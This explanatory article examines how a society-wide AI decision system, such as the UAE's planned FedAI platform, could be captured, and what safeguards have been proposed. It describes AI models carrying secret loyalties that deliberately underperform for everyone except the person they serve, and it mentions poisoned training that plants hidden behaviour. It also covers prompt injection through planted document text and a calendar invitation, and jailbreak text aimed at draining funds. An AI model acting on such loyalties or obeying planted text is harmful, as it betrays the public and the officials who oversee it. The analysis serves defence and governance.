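# Could an AI system that makes decisions for a whole society be hijacked? Control of its code and servers, and the safeguards proposed

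## What a society-wide AI decision system is and what governments have built

An AI decision system is software built around AI models that makes or prepares official decisions and can carry them out by updating registers, making payments or issuing permits. Governments have used simpler software for such work for decades, for example to compute a pension from years of contributions. Unlike a pension calculator, a language model can process a letter, a scanned payslip or a doctor's note. Once a developer connects it to other programs, it can also carry out a chain of steps, such as looking up a record, comparing it with a document and issuing a payment. The industry calls models connected in this way "agentic AI", and the individual programs "agents".

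An AI decision system becomes society-wide when many ministries depend on the same models, platform and data centres, so that whoever controls these shared parts can affect taxes, benefits and licences together. No government yet runs one in full, and most existing uses are piecemeal. In *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, published on Schneier on Security, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that people are already governed "with" AI but will not be fully governed by it soon. Their examples include judges who consult chatbots on the meaning of statutes and private insurers who use algorithms to approve and deny care under Medicare, the US public health insurance for older people. In 2025, Albania gave an AI system called Diella the title of minister. The United Arab Emirates has announced a much larger use of AI than any of these.

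Whether someone could hijack a society-wide AI decision system depends on what its parts are and who controls each one. A single benefit claim passes through nearly all of these parts.

### One claim, from application to appeal

Suppose that Leila, who has just lost her job, applies for housing benefit through a government app. The app checks her digital identity, and the system then collects her earnings from the tax office and her address and household details from the population register. Each register usually belongs to the ministry or agency that keeps it. Governments like to share such records because it saves people from filling in the same form twice. In April 2026 the UAE Cabinet approved a policy of collecting data once and using it across government bodies, and another that makes digital records the official source of core data, according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid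 unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. But if somebody alters Leila's income in the one authoritative register, every office that relies on it gets the same wrong figure, and may have no record of its own to check it against.

Ordinary program code now turns her file into text and sends it to the model with the standing instructions (also called the system prompt), the text an operator gives a model before every task. For housing benefit, these might run to several pages, with rules such as counting savings above a certain sum, treating lodgers as members of the household, and referring the case to an official if two documents disagree. Ministry officials or a contractor usually write them. The instructions resemble an internal circular to caseworkers, but a change to one sentence can take effect in every new case at once, and no caseworker has to agree to follow it.

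The model consists of weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Its developer, usually a private company, either keeps the weights to itself and sells access to the model, or publishes them so that a government can run its own copy. In both cases, an official learns how the model behaves mainly by trying it on cases, because she cannot look through the weights and find the rule for housing benefit as she could in a conventional program.

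Suppose the model recommends refusal and gives a few lines of reasons. The surrounding code then compares the answer with fixed limits, writes the result into the benefits register, and sends either a payment order to the treasury or a letter to Leila. If the code holds the refusal until an official approves it, the system only prepares decisions; otherwise it makes them. A programmer could add or remove the approval step in an afternoon.

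Dubai's electricity and water utility, DEWA, already uses an agent at about this stage. The agent verifies the documents that customers submit with refund applications and matches their proof of payment against the utility's records. DEWA says the agent has reduced incomplete applications by 63% (WAM, the UAE's state news agency, *DEWA transforms 100% of services into agentic AI-powered services in five months*, 2026).

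A government IT agency or a contractor usually maintains the code. Sometimes a private firm controls the entire decision, as the Medicare insurers do. Schneier on Security also describes a newer US programme that pays vendors for using AI to reject requests for treatment that the government considers wasteful. The effect on patients depends on who sets the system's objective. Schneier and Sanders point out that the government could have used the same technology to approve necessary treatment faster.

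All of this runs on servers in a data centre owned by the ministry, a central IT agency or a cloud company. Administrators keep the machines and programs working, which requires privileged access, meaning the right to change a system, its records or its permissions as well as use it. Leila's caseworker can open her file, but an administrator may be able to open everyone's, edit the standing instructions and delete the log entry that recorded the edit. A large system will have privileged accounts at the ministry, the IT agency, the contractor and the cloud company, and there may well be no single list of them.

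New code, weights and instructions reach the running system through the update channel. The developer or the cloud company usually sends them, and the IT agency decides, at least officially, which ones to accept. Because updates are frequent, the system that refused Leila may have changed by the time anyone hears her appeal. If it has, nobody can run her case through the old version again unless somebody kept a copy.

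Leila's appeal goes first to the ministry and then, in most countries, to a tribunal or court. The appeal is the only part of the system she can start herself. It is also a good way to discover that the system has been wrongly steered, provided that a person examines the file afresh. If the ministry sends the appeal to the same model with the same instructions, it will probably get the same answer.

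### Capture, and the powers it gives

Capturing, or hijacking, a system means gaining the ability to steer its decisions without legitimate authority, or beyond the authority one has. The definition depends on authority, not on how people fare under the decisions. A parliament that halves housing benefit has not captured the system, however much the cut hurts claimants, because it has the authority to make that change. A minister may lawfully set the income limit, but if he orders a sentence added that delays claims from districts that voted against him, he has captured the system, even though he didn't break into it. A programming error that wrongly refuses ten thousand people is not capture, because nobody is steering the decisions, but it would be capture if an attacker found the error and used it to steer them. Cases will be hard to classify where the law is vague about who may edit the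 system's instructions.

Control of a system can bring three powers. Someone who can read the system's data and rules learns people's incomes, illnesses and addresses, and which patterns trigger a fraud check. Someone who can change its decisions can pay friends and refuse opponents. Someone who can switch it off can stop a country's benefits on the day they are due. Security engineers call protection against these three powers confidentiality, integrity and availability. Strictly, only the power to change decisions counts as steering, but the other two can easily be turned into it. A person who has seen a judge's medical record can put pressure on the judge, and a person who can halt pensions can demand concessions in return for not doing so.

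The powers also differ in how soon anyone notices their use. A shutdown is obvious within minutes, while reading data may leave no trace outside the access logs. Altered decisions can be the hardest to spot if the captor changes only a small share of them. For example, if a system decides a million claims a year and an instruction switches one in 200 from payment to refusal, 5,000 households are refused. The national refusal rate rises by only half a percentage point, which a statistician might attribute to the economy.

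The parts of Leila's claim give these powers in very different measure:

| Part | Reading | Changing decisions | Switching off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Personal records of everyone in the register | One person or group at a time | Claims stall while a register is offline |
| Weights | Little about claimants; a chance to study the model for weaknesses | All cases, and hard to see by inspection | Until someone restores a copy |
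| Standing instructions | The rules, including fraud triggers | All cases, in text that an auditor can read | One line can send every case to a human queue |
| Surrounding code | Whatever passes through it | Limits, routing, the need for human approval | Yes |
| Update channel | Nothing directly | Anything that an update can replace | One bad update is enough |
| Servers | Whatever the machines hold unencrypted | Possible, with more effort | At once |
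| Administrator accounts | As far as the account's rights go | As far as the account's rights go | Usually |
| Appeal route | The files of people who appeal | Which wrong decisions stand | Correction stops while decisions go on |

### Who might capture it

Outsiders, such as criminals or a foreign intelligence service, start with no rights in the system and have to acquire some, perhaps by stealing an administrator's password or submitting a document written to mislead the model. Insiders, such as administrators, contractors' engineers and caseworkers who can override a result, already have rights. They face few technical obstacles, but they still risk being discovered.

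Suppliers are the model developers, software contractors and cloud companies. They control the update channel, the servers, or both, and often serve many ministries under one contract. A supplier might hijack the system for its own ends or because its home country's government orders it to. In the second case, the system would be under the control of a government with which the customer has no contract.

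Lawful rulers, such as a president, a minister or the head of a security service, command the insiders and sign the suppliers' contracts. Capture by them is the hardest kind to recognise, because each step can look like ordinary administration. For example, an instruction can come from the right office on the right form and still go further than the law allows.

The AI itself could also hijack the system, even without ambitions, if training left it with a disposition at odds with its official purpose and the surrounding code let it act on that disposition. It would not have to break in as an outsider would, because every case already passes through it.

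These groups overlap. A foreign intelligence service that bribes an engineer is an outsider working through an insider, and a ruler who pressures a cloud company is working through a supplier. A safeguard against one captor can also strengthen another. If a ministry locks everyone except the minister's office out of the standing instructions, it keeps out hackers and disloyal engineers but leaves the minister's office free to change them as it likes.

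### The programme in the United Arab Emirates

In April 2026 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that the federal government would move 50% of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years, or by spring 2028. The purpose, according to the official text from Dubai Media Office, was "autonomous execution and decision-making". He also announced that the government would judge ministers and directors general on how well and how quickly they adopted the change. This gives them a strong incentive to move fast, and may discourage them from spending more time on testing.

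The Cabinet approved a full strategy on 25 November. According to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026), the strategy kept the 50% target and added others: training for 80,000 federal employees, at least 50% less time for government operations, a 90% improvement in the quality and accuracy of outputs (the unit is unclear), and at least 90% of agentic AI models and systems in use within secure government infrastructure. The Cabinet also launched FedAI, a shared platform on which federal bodies are to develop and run their agents, with a National AI Gateway as the single point of access. At the same meeting, it approved a cyber crisis framework and a "zero trust" security policy. Zero trust generally means that a system checks every request for access, including those from inside its own network.

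Two days later the government named FedAI's first 17 partners. The list in Emarat Al Youm's *بحضور حمدان بن محمد.. إعلان الدفعة الأولى من شركاء منظومة الذكاء المساعد* includes six North American companies: Amazon Web Services, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. The other eleven are the telecoms operators du and Etisalat, Arabic.AI, EDC, Moro Hub, Open Innovation, SAAL, the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, and three companies in G42's group, Core42, Inception42 and Presight, so the partners are not all independent of one another. Federal bodies will be able to use both commercial and open models. The platform offers "sovereign hosting" for the open ones, so the government can keep their weights on infrastructure under national control.

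WAM's *Inception42, Microsoft move agentic AI from pilots to government, enterprise operations* (2026) describes an arrangement from July that shows one way such firms divide the work. Inception42's Catalyst is for building and managing agents, Core42's Compass supplies them with models and infrastructure, and employees use the finished agents inside Microsoft 365 Copilot. FedAI may divide the work differently. But if a ministry bought this combination for Leila's claim, Microsoft would supply the caseworker's screen, Inception42 the agent behind it, and Core42 the model service underneath. Two of the three companies are in the same group.

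The 90% target allows up to a tenth of the systems, counted by number, to run outside "secure government infrastructure", and these could include important ones. That phrase also doesn't specify who owns the machines or holds the administrator accounts. The July partners promise that customers' data will stay in the country, but this covers only the data's location. Catalyst can run on a customer's own premises, in a sovereign cloud or in a public one.

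Much less is in operation than is planned. The programme's first phase went into building skills, surveying government services and setting priorities, with the ministries' own projects to follow, according to WAM's *Ministerial Council for Artificial Intelligence and Development reviews Second Phase* (2026). In May the minister in charge, Mohammad Al Gergawi, said his Ministry of Cabinet Affairs ran around 140 AI assistants on an existing platform, GovAI, in a speech reported in WAM's *Al Gergawi* (2026). WAM's year-end review in December, *UAE builds future through innovation, infrastructure development* (2026), gives the same figure. Work to link 49 federal bodies to FedAI is still under way, according to Sky News Arabia's *بريسايت" شريك لحكومة الإمارات في تدريب موظفيها*, which also describes a first technical course for 1,000 employees that runs until May 2027. Mira, an assistant meant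 to give the public access to all federal services, opens in March 2027.

The agents that the federal government has described in any detail mostly help employees. In May it launched four, for procurement, tax audits, customer service and technical support. The tax agent improves the checking of data, and the customer-service agent finds information for staff, according to The National's *UAE launches first batch of AI agents to aid tax audits* (2026). The technical-support agent manages IT services, which may require something close to an administrator's rights. In September the Cabinet approved 32 AI advisors for itself, which analyse policies and legislation and make recommendations to ministers, according to WAM's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, sets out three messages* (2026). Anyone who steered these advisors would influence policy, even without access to payments.

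DEWA claims to have gone further, making all 21 of its services agentic in under five months. But DEWA belongs to Dubai, not the federal government, and calling a service "agentic" doesn't show how much an employee still decides.

The same doubt applies to the 50% target. In April the government spoke of autonomous decision-making, but by November the Cabinet's target was for operations "supported by" agentic AI, and the Sky News Arabia article gives it as half of *eligible* operations, which is a smaller number than half of all operations. In Computer Weekly's *UAE targets agentic AI to power half of government operations*, Mohamed Roushdy, chief information officer of the lender Reem Finance, considers the target achievable if it means AI-assisted services, especially simple, high-volume ones. He sees trust, governance and accountability as obstacles to full autonomy in complex matters.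 That seems right, and it means the government could meet its target in 2028 whether officials still approve every contested refusal or hardly any. These two systems would raise quite different concerns about capture. Outside scrutiny may not reveal which one the country has; The Decoder's *The UAE wants half its government run by autonomous AI agents* warns of little oversight in a country without democratic checks and with limited press freedom.

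### One platform or many systems

FedAI's design differs from the separate systems that most governments have, which agencies bought at different times from different firms. The UAE will have both, since DEWA runs its own services and the emirate of Abu Dhabi has a separate plan for an "AI-native" government by 2027, as The Media Line's *UAE Moves To Put AI Agents at the Center of Government* notes.

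The official descriptions of shared platforms leave unclear some details that determine how much power the platforms concentrate. For example, WAM's English account calls FedAI's gateway a single secure point of access, which suggests that every request to a model passes through it. Emarat Al Youm's Arabic account describes it as a place where agencies look up approved suppliers, solutions and technical requirements, which is closer to a catalogue. The gateway could be both. Someone who took control of a catalogue could favour one supplier over another, while someone who controlled the route for every request might read, alter or block the traffic of the whole federal government.

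Schneier and Sanders want governments to use AI in ways that decentralise power. They accept individual judges choosing their own AI tools, but worry about a large technology company's product coming to dominate the courts. There is also a respectable case for a shared platform, because it can afford a good security team and keep uniform logs. Running 49 separate systems means having 49 sets of administrator accounts, some of them managed by one overworked person.

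Suppose, using invented numbers, that a hijacker has a 5% chance each year of taking over any given agency's separate system, and a 1% chance of taking over a well-defended platform shared by all the agencies. With 49 separate systems, independent of one another, a country should expect to lose two or three a year, and the chance of losing at least one is about 92%. The shared platform has a much lower expected loss, about half an agency a year, but all of that loss comes from the one year in a hundred when all 49 agencies fall together. This is practically impossible with separate systems. A finance ministry that budgets for fraud might sensibly prefer the platform, while someone who fears a coup, or a foreign power controlling every payment, has reason to accept the frequent small losses of separate systems.

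The comparison also depends heavily on the agencies being independent. If all 49 rent the same model from the same developer and run it on the same company's servers, they are separate only on the organisation chart, and a captor who reaches the developer can reach every agency.

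## Why control of an automated state confers power

The minister who wants to delay housing benefit in the districts that voted against him would need many people's help if his ministry still ran on paper. A senior official would have to draft the circular, managers would have to pass it on, and several hundred caseworkers would have to hold back the affected files. Any of them could object, work slowly or give the circular to a newspaper. If the ministry uses an AI decision system, he may need only one person who can edit its standing instructions.

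Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the general argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by Forethought, a research institute that studies the transition to advanced AI. They argue that even dictators need soldiers to use force, civil servants to govern and a broad workforce to produce economic output. Because all these people can refuse to cooperate, power stays spread through society to some degree, whatever the constitution provides. AI that could do their jobs would end the ruler's dependence on them.

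People whose work keeps a state running can undo even a successful seizure of power by withdrawing their cooperation. In an interview on episode 46 of AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, Davidson gives the example of a military coup in Ghana. The soldiers needed the rest of society to make the country work, and discontent with their rule became so widespread that they handed power back to a more democratic regime. Automation weakens this check, since a strike by tax clerks does little to a ruler whose software collects the taxes.

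Davidson and his co-authors, writing in April 2025, consider AI far more capable than any that existed then. It would surpass the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers. Most of their scenarios end with drones or robot soldiers, which a benefits system does not control. Still, they expect loyal AI in civilian government to help a leader watch, censor and target opponents. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully. For example, a tax authority with the staff to audit one company in fifty could, with enough AI labour, audit every company that gives money to the opposition, and each audit might be lawful on its own.

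### Three kinds of control that feed one another

Singular loyalty, one of three risk factors in the Forethought paper, is an AI system's open obedience to one leader or a small group. In one of the paper's scenarios, a popular president openly orders AI into the whole executive branch and demands that it put his directives first, with only minimal legal checks. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead. A leader may want obedient software even if he has no plan to seize power. Because his authority is legitimate, it is hard to write down where obedience to him should stop. For example, someone would have to decide whose reading of the law the system should follow when the president and parliament disagree. More reliable AI does not solve the problem, since such a leader wants the system to obey him reliably.

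An AI system has a secret loyalty if it is disposed to serve a particular person or group while appearing to serve its official purpose. "AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) considers an executive of the company that builds the model the likeliest beneficiary, although a government official or a foreign state could also be behind it. Experiments on poisoned training have produced models with hidden behaviour, but the paper judged that in 2025 nobody could easily do this to a prominent model unnoticed. Davidson points out in the AXRP interview that the loyalty also has to stay secret, because somebody might invent a better test five years later and run it on a stored copy of the weights. A president who demands loyalty openly doesn't have this worry, so open loyalty deserves to be taken at least as seriously in a government system.

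Exclusive access means only a few people can use the most capable AI. It can be dangerous even if the state has automated nothing. A leader could ask such a system which legal loophole to use, which rival to prosecute and how to win the next election, while his opponents have only weaker advisers. The authors expect access to narrow in two ways. Rising costs, or a government decision to centralise development, may leave fewer companies building the most capable systems. Within each company, AI may replace the researchers who now need access for their work, while senior people demand unrestricted use.

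Each kind of control makes the others easier to get. Suppose a chief executive has replaced his engineers with AI that openly obeys him. He can order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next model, which builds the same loyalty into its successor, until eventually a ministry buys one of these models. No human engineer has to agree at any point. Exclusive access to stronger tools helps him, because auditors with weaker ones may be unable to find what he has hidden. A head of state with exclusive access can also get political advice on how to have loyal systems adopted and technical advice on whether they are loyal enough to rely on.

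A secret loyalty can in turn create exclusive access. The model works at full strength for the person it serves and deliberately does worse for everyone else, so only that person has the best AI, even though the whole government has a licence. On a shared platform like the UAE's FedAI, the audit office would find that its assistant misses things, but might conclude that the technology isn't very good yet.

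### Fifty officials or three administrators

An order is more likely to succeed when fewer people can stop it. Suppose that an order must pass k officials, that each independently refuses with probability 5%, and that one refusal stops it. The order then succeeds with probability 0.95^k, which is about 8% for 50 officials. If an AI decision system leaves only 3 administrators in the chain, each equally likely to refuse, the probability rises to about 86%.

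But officials do not decide independently. Suppose that all 50 follow the head of their department, who refuses 5% of the time. Each official still refuses 5% of the time, but the order now succeeds in 95% of cases, regardless of the number of officials. Real ministries lie somewhere between full independence and complete deference to the head.

Fear pushes officials towards obeying. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) retells a case from the late Qin court in ancient China. The chancellor Zhao Gao, who was planning a revolt, brought a deer before the emperor and called it a horse. The officials could all see the animal, but only some said it was a deer, while others kept silent or agreed with him. He later had those who had said "deer" prosecuted, and the rest were terrified of him from then on. The proportion of officials who would have refused his orders before this was a poor guide to how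 many would refuse afterwards.

Habit also lowers the refusal rate, though less dramatically. A caseworker who has signed 4,000 routine denials is unlikely to recognise the next one as a political act. If each of the 50 officials has a 1% chance of refusing instead of 5%, the order's chance of success rises from 8% to roughly 60%, even if they decide independently.

Coordination can work for the plotter or against him. In the AXRP interview, Davidson relies on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups by what soldiers expect other soldiers to do. Nobody wants a bloodbath, so everyone wants to be on the winning side, and the plotter's main task is to convince everyone that he has already won. Plotters seize radio stations for this reason. Some call the top commanders together and announce that everyone present has agreed to the coup, and nobody objects. With a tenth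 of the army, a plotter may defeat a majority that would have preferred the old government. By the same logic, a few officials who refuse in public can persuade hundreds of others that refusal is safe. Fifty officials may therefore be a much weaker or much stronger check than one would estimate from 0.95^50.

The average refusal rate also hides differences between orders. Suppose that nine orders in ten are routine and nobody refuses them, while the tenth is outrageous and each official refuses it with probability 50%. The average refusal rate is still 5%. Three officials let through one in eight of the outrageous orders, and fifty let through almost none. This difference barely shows in the share of all orders let through, which is about 91% with three officials and 90% with fifty. A ruler can also handpick three administrators much more easily than fifty officials. If he finds three who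 would each refuse an outrageous order only 5% of the time, its chance of success rises to 86%.

So the calculation gives no usable estimate of how safe a ministry is, but it still supports the main conclusion that a large staff matters most for the orders one would most want stopped. The ruler can dismiss an official who refuses an order, but finding a replacement takes time, and the dismissed official can tell others about the order.

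### Code as law, and the single decider

Whoever controls the software that replaces these officials also gains something close to the power to legislate. The law professor Lawrence Lessig argued in *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace* (1999) that code regulates people as law does. Someone can break a statute and argue about it in court afterwards, but code can make the act impossible. Suppose the law gives Leila 30 days to apply for housing benefit, but the app stops accepting applications after 20. Whoever edited the form has shortened her deadline without a vote in parliament, at least until a court makes the ministry fix the app.

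A conventional program applies rules mechanically, but a language model has to interpret its instructions, as a caseworker does, and may apply a phrase such as "genuine hardship" generously or strictly. A ministry that once had several hundred caseworkers, who would have disagreed with one another, now relies on a single interpreter. Anyone who can make that interpreter stricter can change the effective law for the whole country without changing the published text.

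The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues in *Nexus* (2024) that a system in which one person decides is easier to take over than one in which many do, because an attacker has to manipulate or replace only that person. If a ruler removes the officials who might refuse his orders, he also removes people who might refuse an impostor using his password, or a supplier who has secretly built the model to serve someone else. A ruler who understood this would have a selfish reason to keep some of those officials, but many rulers fear their officials more than their software.

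Harari's point is about how many people make the decisions, and a state can automate its routine work without reducing that number. It could require five people from different institutions to approve any change to the system's standing instructions, so anyone trying to seize control would have to win over or deceive several of them. But automation makes it technically possible for one person to govern alone, which no ruler of a large country could do when every decision needed a clerk.

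### Power without a seizure

In all these accounts somebody gives an order, and Niu, a researcher at Northern Arizona University, thinks they miss the more immediate danger. Power can move to whoever filters the information and drafts the options, while the ruler keeps his title and signs everything. Niu separates *auctoritas*, the formal right to decide, from *potestas*, the practical capacity to govern, and argues that rulers can lose *potestas* without noticing because their *auctoritas* remains intact.

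Two more Chinese examples show how this happens. After the An Lushan Rebellion, the Tang emperors wanted to send military orders faster than the civil service could manage, so they used court eunuchs as messengers. The messengers gradually gained authority to put some reports ahead of others. If news of a famine arrived after the emperor had approved a campaign, it played no part in his decision, even though nobody had forged a document. In 1380, the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to hold all executive power himself, but one man could not answer all the letters from the provinces. A secretariat came to attach a slip with a proposed reply to each letter, and the emperor approved it in red ink. He could always write a different answer, but this was much more work, so he came to depend on the people who wrote the slips.

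A caseworker with an AI assistant is in a similar position. Software searches Leila's file, ranks the documents and passes the highest-ranked ones to the model, which drafts a decision. The caseworker can approve the draft with one click, but to reject it responsibly she has to read the whole file, including the documents the search left out, which is the work the ministry bought the system to avoid. A minister in the UAE would likewise have to read a great deal to discover what one of the Cabinet's AI advisors had omitted. A model's advice may also lean towards what the minister already believes, because developers commonly train models on human approval, and people tend to approve of answers that agree with them.

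Niu uses the childcare benefits scandal in the Netherlands as an example of how sorting people can decide their cases even while officials formally remain in charge. The tax authority used software to score applications for the risk of fraud, and applicants with high scores faced rigid enforcement and debt collection. Caseworkers could in theory review individual files, but in practice they could hardly overcome the presumption of guilt. The scandal supports Niu's claim, but it is not evidence of hijacking, since the harm occurred without anyone seizing control of the system.

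Niu also offers a statistical test, which is much weaker evidence. It uses 80 observations from ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024. In years after a country's online public services had improved, a public database was less likely to contain any AI incident from that country. Taken at face value, a rise of 0.1 on a 0-to-1 index of online services goes with a fall of about ten percentage points in that probability. The result falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level. A second method gives a significant result but uses only six countries. Niu concedes that the data cannot distinguish a government that hides its failures from one that has fewer of them. The database also includes AI incidents of every kind, including those at private companies, so it is only loosely related to government paperwork.

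The historical argument is more convincing than the statistics, and it adds a point that the refusal calculation leaves out, that an official can refuse an outrageous order only if she sees it. If the minister has the search software rank proof of hardship lower for certain districts, fifty caseworkers may sign unjust refusals in good faith. Keeping the whole staff in place would then do very little to protect claimants.

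The person who benefits also doesn't have to hold office. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice on global problems, describes a future in an interview with Hadshar in which elections continue and voters grow richer, while a handful of oligarchs behind the scenes decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. This would be hard to classify under the definition of capture used here, because each oligarch might be acting within his rights as an owner or adviser, even though nobody had given the group authority to govern.

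### Objections to the argument

One objection is that people have always managed to capture states run by humans, as Zhao Gao did. By Forethought's own count, there were more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, all carried out with human soldiers. Venezuela was a democracy for decades, and by 2020 observers widely considered it authoritarian. In such cases, according to Davidson, the head of state usually fills courts and legislatures with loyalists, and human officials carry out the policy.

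This does show that human refusal was never a dependable safeguard, but the comparison Davidson and his co-authors make between human loyalists and AI systems still holds. A ruler who relies on human loyalists has to find them, reward them and keep them committed to a shared cause, and they can still desert him. Mature democracies have rarely suffered military coups, largely because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Automation is most dangerous where human refusal works well. In a country whose officials already obey out of fear, automation changes less about who makes decisions, although it may make the existing ruler harder to remove.

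Another objection is that fixed rules can bind a ruler better than people can. A caseworker may give in to pressure from a minister's office, but a payment limit in the code applies to everyone, including the minister's friends. The Forethought paper also relies on this possibility. It calls for developers to train AI systems to follow the law, which would include refusing unlawful orders, and notes that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms of service on its own.

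However, a rule in software binds a ruler only while he cannot change it. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that people in authority may remove safeguards that have become inconvenient. Forethought concedes this but argues that removable rules still help, because many people would seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

Somebody also has to interpret the rules. The AI could be trained to follow the rulings of a court or committee, but if it deferred completely, that body could stage a coup. Courts don't have that power today, because the army would probably ignore a supreme court that baselessly claimed the powers of parliament and government. A society with fixed rules therefore still needs people who can refuse to comply, especially where somebody can change the rules or decide what they mean.

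The last objection is that governments adopt technology slowly, which gives institutions time to respond. The UAE's programme gives this some support, since most of the federal AI agents described so far assist employees. Davidson sees similar obstacles in the military. A real army would use hundreds of specialised systems, contractors would review their designs, and one company might find it too difficult to control them all secretly.

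Institutions may not be able to use the time, though. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI that can replace human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. If legislatures and regulators kept to their old timetables, they would have less than a tenth of the usual time to respond to each change. Even during the pandemic, US drug regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results were announced, possibly because the rules required them to publish notice at least 15 days ahead. The argument is weaker if such fast progress is unlikely.

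Gradual adoption has a drawback at any pace, because the check weakens without disappearing on a particular day. Suppose a ministry stops replacing officials who retire, and the chain of fifty shrinks to forty and then to twenty. Under the independent model, an improper order's chance of success rises from 8% to 13% and then to 36%, and each step appears in the budget as a saving. If Niu is right, the check may weaken even earlier, while all fifty officials are still employed and approving drafts.

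### How likely is it?

Davidson puts the likelihood of an AI-enabled coup over the next 30 years at 10%, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, a rebroadcast of Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments (with Tom Davidson)* (July 2025). Because no such coup has happened yet, the figure is not based on past cases. It is one researcher's judgement of how likely the three risk factors are to arise and lead to a successful coup, and it depends on the same conditions they do, above all that AI becomes far more capable than it was in 2025. Someone who expects slower progress, or more resistance from officials and courts, could reasonably choose a much lower number.

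The estimate also covers only the seizure of a whole country, not how often a minister will quietly delay benefits in districts he disfavors. He could do that without drones or a superhuman strategist.

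## Attacks from outside: break-ins, manipulated inputs and rogue AI agents

Unlike the minister who wants to steer housing benefit, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service starts with only the access any claimant has, through a public website and an application form. To get further, it can steal someone's credentials, steal the model, or write an input that makes the system misuse the permissions it already has.

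### Stolen credentials and stolen weights

A credential is a password, key or digital token that shows a computer who is making a request. The computer can't tell the owner from a thief with a copy, so a stolen credential gives an outsider the owner's rights. In 2017 Chinese military hackers entered the credit-reporting company Equifax through a flaw in a web portal for consumer complaints. They then found usernames and passwords that opened other parts of the network, and copied personal information about 147 million people over four months, as Schneier (2021) recounts in *The Coming AI Hackers*. A government app that takes benefit claims is also a public portal with more sensitive systems behind it. The most valuable credentials there would be an administrator's, which might let a thief edit the standing instructions for every claim.

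Stealing a model's weights gives much less control, at least at first, because the thief only has a copy and the ministry's own model keeps working as before. But the thief can test thousands of forged letters on the copy and submit only the one that works, so the ministry never sees the failures. A government that runs a model with published weights, as the UAE's FedAI platform allows, lets anyone do this from the start, but depends less on the developer.

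Developers who keep their weights private need to know which thieves they can keep out. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, defined five security levels for this in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). Each level adds a stronger kind of attacker that the developer could probably stop:

1. amateurs
2. professional hackers looking for easy opportunities
3. cybercrime syndicates and insiders
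4. standard operations by the most capable state hacking agencies
5. those agencies' top-priority operations

A model that decides a country's benefits and taxes would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services, so it would need at least level 4. The upper levels are inconvenient for a busy government, because every connection ministries use to send cases to the model is also a possible route to its weights.

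### Text written to steer the model

An attacker may be able to manipulate the system without stealing anything, by adding instructions to the documents it reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. A conventional program keeps its instructions apart from its data. When Leila types her name into a form, the program stores the name and does not execute it, unless the programmer has made a mistake. A language model receives the standing instructions, Leila's letter and her payslip as one sequence of text. Developers mark where each part begins and train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but this is a learned tendency that sometimes fails. Suppose Leila's landlord adds a line to the tenancy agreement telling the reader to skip the rent check. A caseworker would ignore it, and the model probably would too, but nobody can guarantee that it always will.

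Average failure rates can make the problem look smaller than it is. Suppose a ministry handles a million claims a year, 10,000 of them contain planted text, and the model obeys such text once in a thousand times. Ten attempts then succeed, which is trivial compared with ordinary fraud. But if someone who can practise on a copy of the model finds a wording that works half the time and sells it to all 10,000 cheats, 5,000 succeed. A ministry that had tested the model only on clumsy attempts would have no warning of this.

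Even then, 5,000 cheats who each get one claim approved have not captured the system, because none of them controls the outcome of anyone else's case. Somebody who writes text that appears in many people's files comes closer to capturing it. For example, a firm whose payroll software prints payslips for 200,000 workers could add a line to all of them, and that line could make claims fail as well as succeed.

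The text can manipulate the model without containing an instruction. Schneier defines a hack as exploiting a system in a way that follows its rules but subverts their intent, and he counts tax avoidance as an example. Advisers who compared enough decisions might learn that the model treats the words "sudden separation" as proof of hardship, and coach every client to use them. This is hard to call capture, since accountants have always done something similar with tax forms. But the ministry would lose some control over who gets paid, and blocking forbidden commands would not restore it.

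### Buterin's competing models and human juries

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, thinks manipulation of this kind makes it a mistake to put one AI in charge of public money. Blockchain projects often hold a common fund and have to decide which contributors to pay. In a post on 13 September 2025, he wrote that if an AI allocates the money, people will put a jailbreak (text meant to make a model drop its rules) plus "gimme all the money" in as many places as they can. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) reproduces the post.

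He was responding to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, co-founder of EdisonWatch. According to The Daily Hodl (2025), Miyamura's experiment suggested that a calendar invitation with hidden commands could trick ChatGPT into giving away private data, and that the attacker would need only the victim's email address. An assistant that reads a calendar also takes in invitations from strangers, just as a benefits model has to read whatever claimants send.

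Buterin proposes an open market instead, which he calls "info finance". Anyone may contribute a model or demand a check on a model's decisions, and a human jury evaluates the results. An attacker would then face several models instead of a single fixed one, and anyone who spotted a manipulated decision could challenge it.

A government could afford the labour. If juries of three spent half an hour on each of 10,000 cases, or 1% of the ministry's million, they would need 15,000 hours a year, about nine full-time jobs. Choosing the right cases to check is harder. Open entry also lets in a contributor who has built a model to favour his friends. Suppose he gains 50,000 euros from a decision if nobody checks it, and forfeits a deposit if a jury checks it and catches him. If juries checked a random 2% of decisions, the deposit would have to be about 2.45 million euros to make cheating unprofitable,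 which would also keep out most honest contributors. If suspicious outsiders raised the chance of a check to 50%, a deposit of 50,000 euros would be enough.

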